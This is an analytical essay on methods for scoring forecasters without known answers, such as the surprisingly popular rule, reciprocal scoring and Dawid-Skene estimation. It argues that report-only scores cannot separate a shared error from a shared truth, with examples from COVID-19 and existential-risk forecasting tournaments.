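If the whole group says that only the back of the tongue tastes bitterness, and everyone predicts that the whole group will say so, the information score is ln(1/1) = 0 and the prediction score is also zero. The mistake is neither rewarded nor exposed, because a group that unanimously names Paris as the capital of France, and predicts that it will, gets the same scores.

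The result is much the same if people agree but expect some dissent. If everyone says yes and predicts that 95% will say yes, each person gains 0.05 for a surprisingly common answer and loses 0.05 for an inaccurate prediction. The surprisingly popular rule picks the unanimous answer, since no other option has any votes.

If everyone else predicts that nobody will disagree, the predicted share for a lone dissenter's answer is zero or close to it, and the formula may require dividing by zero. Carvalho and Larson avoid this by mixing a small, equal share for every option into both the predictions and the results. With a weight of 1% on this adjustment, a lone dissenter among 100 people gets an information score of about +1.1. She gets the same score whether she alone knows the truth or has misread the question.

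### Later tests on people

The surprisingly popular rule has been less successful at predicting future events than it was in the original experiments. Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested it on the 2017 American football season and first reported that it did better than most media pundits when they used only people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They later explained in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* that a coding error had led them to use the wrong predictions about other people's answers. According to Lehmann, the rule did slightly worse than the pundits after the correction.

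Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further tests. Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, and a group of mostly basketball fans predicted 465 games. The researchers also quizzed everyone to find out who knew the subject well. The table shows how often each method was right, with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

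| Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football: best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections: all workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections: self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Elections: best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball: all participants | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

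The rule did slightly better than majority voting among people who had shown that they knew the subject, but worse among people who only said they did. Its biggest lead was only 3.5 races out of 110 (counting a tie as half), among the workers who scored best on the political quiz.

Small tests may miss a real advantage. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, which assumed perfect reasoning, tests with 30 people answering 50 questions showed a statistically significant advantage over majority voting only 40% of the time. Lehmann offers another reason for the weak results: many of the forecasters in the sports studies barely did better than chance, so there was little knowledge for any method to find.

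The informed-minority condition also helps explain why the rule works better for capitals than for football. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes crowds in which some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups. Some people know Pennsylvania's capital, but nobody knows in advance who will win a football game, and an expert's private information may only move her estimate of a team's chance of winning from 55% to 60%.

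Other attempts to use people's predictions about each other have had mixed results. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues (2022) replicated the original findings but found no significant advantage over majority voting in their own study. A variant that gives more weight to people whose forecasts differ from what they expect others to say did significantly better than the original rule. Palley and Soll (2019) used similar questions to correct averages that overcount shared information. The correction helped when people estimated a coin's bias in a controlled experiment, but it helped less with grocery prices and reduced errors by only about 1% for college basketball.

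Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, had more success with harder questions. They asked 720 online workers to compare sets of four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and few people could sensibly predict what share of the group would choose each ranking. Some workers therefore gave their own ranking and guessed which ranking would be most common. The researchers split the rankings into pairs, such as Russia against Kenya, and applied the surprisingly popular rule to each pair.

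The workers' rankings and their predictions about each other were both about as inaccurate as random guesses, but combining them produced much better results. When workers gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, the method had fewer errors than any of the standard voting rules that Hosseini and colleagues tried. Collecting more detailed predictions improved accuracy more than collecting more detailed votes did.

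But this method still needed some ground truth. Hosseini and colleagues needed two settings to turn rankings into numerical predictions, and they chose them by checking the results against the correct answers to 15 of the 60 questions. An organiser with no correct answers would have to guess those settings or borrow them from a different set of questions.

### Mistaken beliefs about what others know

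People can also be wrong about how much their information overlaps with everyone else's. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show how this mistake can hide the truth from a group that has enough evidence to prove it. Their example is abstract, but it can be restated with a broken machine. The fault must be in the valve, the pump or the wiring, and all three are equally likely. One engineer has tested the pump and found no fault, and another has done the same with the wiring. Together, their results prove that the valve is broken.

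Suppose the organiser uses a truth serum to get an honest probability from each engineer and then announces the results. Both engineers say there is a 50% chance that the valve is broken, while their uninformed colleagues say 33%. Everyone can see that two people have each ruled out one of the other causes, but not which cause each ruled out. If everyone believes that the two engineers ruled out different causes, the group concludes that the valve is certainly broken. If everyone believes that both engineers ran the same test, the group settles on 50%. Osipov and Osipov also consider a group that is unsure how far the tests overlap and treats every degree of overlap as equally likely. It settles on about 69%.

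Everyone in this example is honest and reasons correctly from their beliefs, and nobody started with a false belief about the machine. The error is about the other engineers, and it is a natural one, because people in the same field often do rely on the same sources. Repeating the survey doesn't help, since the answers are now exactly what everyone expects.

Osipov and Osipov stress that they are applying the truth serum to a task Prelec did not design it for, and that their example does not count against its general use. For open scientific problems, they propose a different system, in which experts trade in a play-money market and share their evidence in a chat. The engineers could then tell each other which part they had tested.

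## What happens to reciprocal scoring when the best forecasters are wrong together?

The surprisingly popular rule is designed to find knowledge that most of a group lacks. With reciprocal scoring, the organiser instead chooses forecasters who have been accurate in the past and uses their median forecast in place of the truth. If these forecasters share a misconception, people get better scores by repeating it.

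### Predicting a panel of good forecasters

Karger and colleagues recommend dividing forecasters with strong track records into two groups that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and her prize shrinks as the squared distance between her forecast and that median grows. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, she should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best guess about the median is her best guess about the truth, and she reports what she believes. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

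There can be other Schelling points. Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win only if their estimates of pandemic deaths match, could all say zero instead of doing the serious modelling that leads to 500 million. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does. An answer like zero can then never win, so Bob and Charlie do the modelling too, provided the prize is worth the effort. They don't need to know which forecaster always does it, and the argument holds equally for a million forecasters.

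It also requires everyone who does the modelling to expect the others to reach the same answer, but that answer doesn't have to be right. If the standard data on past pandemics are badly wrong, all three can work hard, answer 500 million and collect the prize. If Charlie alone notices the flaw and correctly answers 800 million, nobody wins.

Karger and colleagues suggest safeguards against bias, withheld information, laziness and cheating. Organisers can recruit people whose records show little bias, and form large teams that share information freely. To discourage laziness, they can require visible contributions to team discussions and have outside judges reward good written reasoning. To stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating, they can keep membership anonymous, add more teams, or compare each forecast with those of randomly chosen people on other teams.

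### A test on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the temperature in New York, the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 deaths in India. For each, they gave a median and four other percentiles, such as the value they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below.

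The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed on closeness to the outcome, which the researchers called Brier scoring. Another competed on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people who had ranked among the best in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers are better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.)

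| Group | People | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both did clearly better than the lottery. On all five percentiles, Brier scoring had a small but statistically significant advantage (p = 0.03). The typical participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 under Brier scoring and 37 in the control group.

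People will therefore work about as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to predict actual outcomes, and they lose little accuracy. But this panel's members were the most accurate forecasters in the study. The instructions also told participants that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

Participants in the reciprocal group seem to have followed that advice and forecast the epidemic itself, without trying to work out how superforecasters might see it differently. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 under reciprocal scoring and 118,000 under Brier scoring, while the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. Someone who has no idea how the panel might be wrong faces almost the same task under either method, so it isn't surprising that the two groups did equally well.

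An organiser who extends this result to questions that never resolve has to assume that the panel is accurate on those questions too. The experiment couldn't test this, because it needed outcomes to measure accuracy. Its questions concerned the next few weeks and came with links to historical data. Superforecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve, and none of them has had feedback on a forecast about the next century. A more demanding experiment would use resolvable questions on which the panel was badly wrong, and test whether participants who suspected this reported their own beliefs or the panel's mistaken forecast.

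### Ranking COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that nobody could check. They recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and paid each person according to the squared distance between her forecasts and the other team's medians. Over two weeks, the forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then re-estimated the 2020 total for each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. Subtracting these forecasts from the original one gave the estimated number of lives each policy would save.

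The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020. They estimated about 27,500 lives saved for the stay-at-home order alone, 21,000 for the mask mandate alone, and none for a $20 billion vaccine prize. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Karger and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the method gives stable rankings. The teams had not communicated, but their members drew on published epidemiological models, clinical studies and news stories, much of which was available to both teams. Relying on the same sources would have made the teams agree whether or not those sources were accurate.

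The median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance to a 2021 total above 300,000. Most of these forecasters were wrong in the same direction by a wide margin, despite their records and research, and their reciprocal scores could not have revealed this.

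The policy ranking may have been right despite the error. If a forecaster's totals are too low by the same amount with and without a policy, the difference between them is still correct. If she underestimates the whole epidemic by a quarter, she will probably underestimate the lives saved by each policy by about a quarter too, which leaves the policies in the same order.

A false belief about one policy would do more damage. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later analyses found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because the order they asked about was stricter than most that American states tried. The later analyses had to estimate what would have happened without each policy, so they cannot settle whether the forecasters shared a misconception.

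### How a shared error cancels

Suppose every forecast is the truth, plus an error b that everyone shares, plus a private error e that differs from person to person and averages zero. In a large group, the private errors nearly cancel, so the other group's median is close to the truth plus b. A forecaster's distance from that median is

(truth + b + e) − (truth + b) = e

The score no longer includes the shared error. Suppose a disease will kill 400,000 people, but both groups rely on a model that predicts 300,000. Individual forecasts typically differ from the model's prediction by 30,000. The table gives expected squared distances, with deaths counted in thousands.

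| Forecaster | From the other group's median | From the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Typical forecaster | 900 | 10,900 |
| Repeats the model's 300,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Knows the truth and reports 400,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The forecaster who reports the truth receives a penalty of b², or 100² = 10,000, about eleven times the typical forecaster's penalty. She does worse than the typical forecaster whenever the shared error is larger than the typical private one. The organiser sees an average squared distance of 900 whether the groups are 100,000 too low, 100,000 too high or right on average.

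If the groups make different errors, their medians will differ, and the organiser can tell that at least one group is wrong, though not which one. Separate groups therefore help only to the extent that they have different misconceptions.

A larger prize makes the problem worse for someone who knows the truth. In Karger and colleagues' formal model, a forecaster dislikes being far from the truth, with weight α, and being far from the average forecast, with weight π, which the organiser can raise by paying more. The model assumes that b is zero. If b is not zero, and one forecaster knows both the truth and b, she chooses her report f to minimise

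α(f − truth)² + π(f − truth − b)²

Her best report is the truth plus bπ/(α + π). In the example above, she reports 350,000 if the two weights are equal and 325,000 if the organiser triples π. A larger prize also encourages the other forecasters to do more research, but in this model research reduces only their private errors, so their forecasts cluster more tightly around the wrong number.

The COVID-19 tournament showed signs of this behaviour. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. Four said they did so because the other team might be biased, and three because they might have information it lacked. Seven said their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". The adjustments were small, about 15% on average by the forecasters' own estimates,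 but the scoring rewards forecasters for relying on that guide even when they suspect that both teams are wrong.

### Fifty people and one source

One safeguard is to use large teams, which can discover facts that individuals might miss. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a useful article in an uncommon language. She thinks each person on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information. If that team has 50 members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. She can therefore assume that the other team knows it and use it in her forecast.

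This calculation assumes that each person's chance of hearing about the article is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all 50 people rely on the same newsletter, which has a 10% chance of mentioning the article. Each person still has a 10% chance of hearing about it, but either they all hear about it or none of them does. The whole team therefore has a 90% chance of missing it, so the forecaster should leave the article out.

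Most real teams fall somewhere in between. If the 50 people divide their attention among five independent newsletters, the chance that all of them miss the article is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten newsletters it is 35%. Adding people who read the same newsletters doesn't change these figures. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But fifty copies of one model may be no more likely to find the article than one copy.

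Those who find the article must also convince enough of their colleagues to move the team's median. If discoveries were independent, about five of the 50 people would find it. If those five kept it to themselves, the median would hardly move, because the other 45 would still give their old forecasts. But colleagues are likely to resist a fact that contradicts a misconception they share.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

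The largest use of reciprocal scoring so far was in a tournament on threats to human survival. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources. It published its report on the tournament as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had recently argued for using reciprocal scoring in this field to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

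Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that reciprocal scoring applied to questions about the years after 2030. Karger, the institute's research director, described the payments in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024. For short-run questions, the institute set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For long-run questions, participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but only their predictions of others' answers could earn them a reward.

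This design removes the penalty for disagreeing. A forecaster who believes everyone else is wrong can say so in her own forecast and still be paid for predicting theirs. But she isn't paid for getting her own long-run forecast right, and the tournament's published risk estimates come mainly from those unrewarded forecasts.

The superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. In both groups, the people who best predicted their peers' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports the following medians for AI, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

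| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters: best fifth at predicting peers | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts: best fifth at predicting peers | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict their peers well also predict the world well, these figures are a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar considers this plausible and mentions evidence that the two skills are correlated on short-run questions, but adds that nobody knows whether the correlation holds over decades. Also, the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

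Hadshar points to another possible explanation, that the superforecasters knew each other's opinions. They were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, but no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters form a fairly small social group and spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, and knowing the group's opinions helps in this contest whether or not those opinions are right.

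People may also project their own views onto others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. Suppose each person's guess about the superforecasters' median is halfway between the true median, 0.38%, and their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will guess about 5% and miss by almost five percentage points. Someone who puts it at 0.01% will guess about 0.2% and miss by less than 0.2 points. If the score measures distance in percentage points, the worried forecaster does far worse, even if 10% is the better estimate of the risk. People with low estimates could therefore predict their peers better than worried people do, even if neither group is right about the risk.

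The tournament also gives reason to doubt that large teams will spread important facts. Participants spent four months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, yet neither superforecasters nor experts changed their forecasts much towards the other group's. Some may have had good reasons to keep their views. But if forecasters rarely change their minds, someone who discovers a shared mistake will struggle to shift the median.

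Readers can at least tell from the large gap between the two groups' estimates that one group must be badly wrong. Karger cautions that the right answer may not lie between the estimates, because both could be too high or both too low.

### The record on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

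| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These questions were scored on accuracy, but reciprocal scoring would have penalised a more accurate forecast on the Olympiad question. Someone who gave AI a 60% chance of a gold medal by July 2025 would have had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.95 for someone who gave the superforecasters' 2.3%. If the organisers had instead scored both people by squared distance from 2.3%, the first would have had a penalty of 0.33 and the second none.

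The superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were even more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but no more accurate than extrapolating the current trend.

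More recent forecasts of AI have missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. An organiser who scored those leaders against a panel of superforecasters would have given low marks to some of the most accurate people.

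Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI systems reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and it reached that level in April. Experts made large errors too. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

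Todd's account of his own mistakes shows how careful people can all forecast too low. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who saw the same data and made the same sensible compromise would have made a similar error. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, so they did not underestimate everything.

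This is only indirect evidence about reciprocal scoring. The tournament questions with known answers covered the next few years and used ordinary scoring, whereas those with reciprocal scoring concern catastrophes after 2030. Todd's comparisons come from other panels and surveys. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will master mathematics and still be right that it is unlikely to cause human extinction. But the record shows that forecasters with excellent reputations can make the same mistake about AI, so an organiser cannot assume that they share no error on the longer-run questions.

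We also can't tell from the record whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero.

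## Can any score built only from reports tell a shared error from a shared truth?

No score built only from reports can tell a shared error from a shared truth unless the organiser also assumes something about where the forecasters' errors come from. The previous sections found failures in particular methods, but a short argument shows that every formula using only the reports has this limit.

### Two worlds with the same reports

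Suppose three forecasters answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question has a popular answer, which is "yes" half the time, and each forecaster independently gives it with 90% probability. In the first world, the popular answer is always true. In the second, it is a myth on one question in five, as in the quiz that Nora and Peter took, and a popular "yes" is as likely to be a myth as a popular "no". The table shows how often each pattern of reports should occur and how often the majority is right.

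| Reports | Questions (both worlds) | Majority right in the first world | Majority right in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 3,650 | 3,645 | 2,917 |
| Two yes, one no | 1,350 | 1,215 | 999 |
| One yes, two no | 1,350 | 1,215 | 999 |
| Three no | 3,650 | 3,645 | 2,917 |

The majority is right on 97% of questions in the first world and 78% in the second. But the organiser sees only the reports, and every pattern of reports is equally common in both worlds.

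The organiser calculates a score from the reports, perhaps with some random choices, such as which peers to compare. If the reports have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so does anything he calculates from them. Suppose he treats certain scores as a warning of a shared error, and this warning gives a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world. In the second world, where the error is real, the warning will also go off only 5% of the time, however many questions he asks.

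Recruiting more forecasters of the same kind would not help either. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as one AI model answers each question more times, the accuracy of its most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model is more likely to give the right answer than any other. In the second world, that share is 80%.

The argument also applies to scores that use people's confidence or their predictions of each other's answers, provided those reports are the same in both worlds too. They will be if everyone learned from the same textbook and has seen no sign that it contains mistakes. The Bayesian truth serum can help only when a myth affects people's predictions differently than a truth would.

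The reports can show other things, such as that the forecasters are not guessing at random, but they cannot change the odds between these two worlds. An organiser who starts out thinking that the first world is nine times as likely as the second should still think so after reading all 30,000 reports.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version for AI models that sort items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. Let θ be the share of comments that are toxic, q₁ the distribution of the models' reports on toxic comments, and q₀ their distribution on harmless ones. The organiser observes only the mixture

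p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)q₀

If q₁ and q₀ both equal p, this equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. For example, the models may agree because they all react to swear words, even if swearing has nothing to do with toxicity. Chen and colleagues also show that it doesn't help to assume toxic comments attract at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones, because the numbers could still be equal. If a method always reports an interval for θ that has a 95% chance of containing the true value in every such case, that interval must be the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

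### Assumptions that break the tie

A common assumption is that most forecasters do better than chance. This rules out a world where the popular answer is always false, but not the second world, where each forecaster is right 74% of the time.

Under the formula that Chen and colleagues give, the possible range of θ widens as this assumption weakens. Suppose a model calls half the comments toxic. If the organiser knows that it is right at least 90% of the time on both toxic and harmless comments, the toxic share θ must be between 44% and 56%. If he knows only that it is right at least 60% of the time, the range is 17% to 83%, and at 50% it is 0% to 100%.

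A second assumption is that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, early studies of medical tests made the same kind of assumption, that test results were correlated only because of the patient's true disease status.

In the example, any two forecasters agree on 82% of the questions. If each is right with probability a and their errors are independent, they should agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 82% when a is either 90% or 10%. An organiser who also assumes that forecasters beat chance will conclude that they are 90% accurate. He will be correct in the first world and 16 percentage points too high in the second. The reports are the same in both worlds, so only his assumption of independence rules out the second.

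He cannot confirm that assumption from the reports. They may show that errors are independent given some hidden factor, but in the second world that factor is the popular answer. With three forecasters, he can barely test this independence, because the eight possible patterns of reports give him seven independent frequencies and the model has seven unknowns: the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", and two error rates for each forecaster.

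The organiser might instead assume that an informed minority exists. In both worlds, one forecaster disagrees with the other two on 2,700 questions. The dissenter is right on 270 of these in the first world and on 702 in the second, but the organiser sees only the disagreements, not which forecaster is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 AI models that took a legal test. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

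### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a way to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes when nobody knows the right answers, and applied it to patient records. Their model assumes that observers make errors independently.

The calculation starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It compares each observer's reports with this guess to estimate her error rates, then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, Yao, Mathew and colleagues (2024) extended the method to answers from several language models. Their version identified true answers better than the alternatives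 they tested on three sets of questions.

In the first world, the method correctly estimates that each forecaster is 90% accurate and that a unanimous answer has a 99.9% chance of being true. It gives the same estimates in the second world, where only 80% of unanimous answers are true.

Suppose Nora, who knows every answer, and Peter, who always believes the popular one, join a large group of these forecasters in the second world. The method infers the hidden factor that best explains why people agree, which here is the popular answer, and treats it as the truth. It therefore estimates Peter's accuracy at 100%, because he always gives the popular answer, and Nora's at 80%, because she gives it on 80% of the questions. In fact, Nora's accuracy is 100% and Peter's is 80%.

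In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) use a similar model to score forecasters. They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough questions and forecasters, the expected score equals what a proper scoring rule would give if the organiser knew the truth. This guarantee is much stronger than that of most peer-based methods.

This method treats a random peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth and corrects for the noise. The organiser estimates the peer's error rates from how often one forecaster says "yes", how often two both do, and how often three all do. In the example, these frequencies are 50%, 41% and 36.5%, which imply an error rate of 10% if the organiser assumes that forecasters beat chance.

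Suppose the organiser wants to give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The corrected score is then 1.125 for matching the peer and −0.125 for not matching. Peter matches 90% of the time, so his expected score is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.00. Nora matches 74% of the time, so hers is 0.80. The correction has given each of them the other's true accuracy instead of their own.

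Liu and colleagues state the independence assumption and say that no method can guarantee honest forecasts without knowing the outcomes if forecasters have "side information" that lets them coordinate. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their scores tracked accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did, so the assumption can be close enough to true to be useful, but they needed the outcomes to find that out.

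Some researchers add information that the reports don't contain. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels from two AI classifiers. With only two classifiers, the method always has more unknowns than independent frequencies to estimate them from, so the researchers built in an expectation that each classifier would usually be right and started the calculation from 400 human labels.

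### When everyone swaps yes and no

If every forecaster reports the opposite of what she believes on every question, people who would have agreed still agree, and the frequencies of their reports are the same except that "yes" and "no" are swapped. Any score that uses only the reports and treats "yes" and "no" alike will therefore be the same as if everyone had reported honestly.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* shows that no method can guarantee that honest reporting always pays more than every relabelled version of it if the method isn't given the forecasters' common prior. The proof compares two groups. In the first, people report their signals honestly. In the second, the signals' labels are swapped, and people swap them back when they report. Both groups submit the same reports and have the same expectations about their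 peers, so any such method must pay them the same. The practical danger is small, because the whole group would have to coordinate on the same swap.

One extra fact can also solve the problem. Liu and colleagues assume that the organiser knows whether the true answer is "yes" more than half the time. If 60% of the true answers are "yes", a group that swaps its reports will make the figure look like 40%. This would not work in the example, where "yes" and "no" are equally common. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) avoids the mirror-image solution by requiring each test to be at least as likely to be positive for sick patients as for healthy ones.

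Shared misconceptions are harder to correct than swapped labels because they reverse only some answers. If an organiser knows that a group has swapped its labels, he can swap all the answers back. But he cannot work out which of a group's beliefs are false just from knowing that the group is usually right.

### Finding a second common factor

Defenders of these methods can reply that the example is too simple, because its three forecasters have only the popular answer in common. In a larger group, several people may know the truth, and the pattern of their disagreement with everyone else could reveal that the popular answer is a myth.

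Suppose Omar, who also knows every answer, joins Nora in the second world. If their answers were connected only through the popular answer, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. They agree on all of them, so the organiser can tell, without knowing any of the answers, that they have something else in common.

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turned this idea into a general test. If one hidden factor explains all the agreement, the correlation between any two people is the product of their correlations with that factor. So if the organiser splits any four people into two pairs and multiplies the two pairs' correlations, the result is the same for every split. Two ordinary forecasters have a correlation of 0.64, and each has a correlation of 0.48 with Nora and with Omar. Pairing Nora with Omar gives 1 × 0.64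 = 0.64, but pairing each of them with an ordinary forecaster gives 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, and the results differ because there is a second factor.

Jaffe and colleagues use these differences to sort reporters into groups, each with its own hidden "teacher" whose answers the members repeat with some errors. They tested the method on more than a hundred programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA. The dependencies it found without an answer key closely matched those the researchers measured with one. On one dataset, accounting for the groups gave an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 2.3% for a method that assumed independence and 4.3% for majority voting.

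But the organiser cannot learn from the test which factor is the truth. Suppose the popular answer is always true, and Nora and Omar are replaced by two readers of a contrarian website that rejects that answer on a random fifth of the questions. They always agree with each other and differ from everyone else exactly as often as Nora and Omar did. The organiser sees the same large and small camps, although the small camp is now wrong.

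Jaffe and colleagues' formula for the correlation between two reporters with the same teacher does not involve the truth. To find the truth, their method assumes that different teachers make independent errors. Dawid and Skene made the same assumption about the reporters themselves.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) takes a related approach to AI agents, counting all those built on the same base model as roughly one vote. This stops fifty copies of one model from outvoting three independent ones. If several base models have learned the same misconception, though, each group will still vote for it. The method is meant only to rank the agents by reliability, not to estimate how often each is right.

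Statistical checks for dependence can also flag the wrong reporters. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated results from four medical tests, the first two of which tended to make the same mistakes on sick patients. They fitted about half a million simulated datasets with a model that assumed independent errors, then looked for pairs of tests whose results the model explained badly. A common check flagged the first and second tests 12% of the time and the third and fourth, whose errors were independent, 65% of the time. It wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests more often when there was more data, 47% of the time with 500 patients and 80% with 5,000.

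In one typical case, the first two tests agreed on 87% of patients and every other pair on 82%. Because of the extra agreement, the model estimated especially high accuracy for the first two tests. Fitting their results made it underestimate how often the other two would agree, so the other two looked suspicious. The check worked in some cases where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

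Allowing for every possible dependence between tests can add too many unknowns. Four tests give 15 independent frequencies, and the basic model already has nine unknowns. A separate dependence for each pair of tests, among both the sick and the healthy, would add 12 more, for a total of 21. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that with too many such terms, the data cannot determine a unique estimate.

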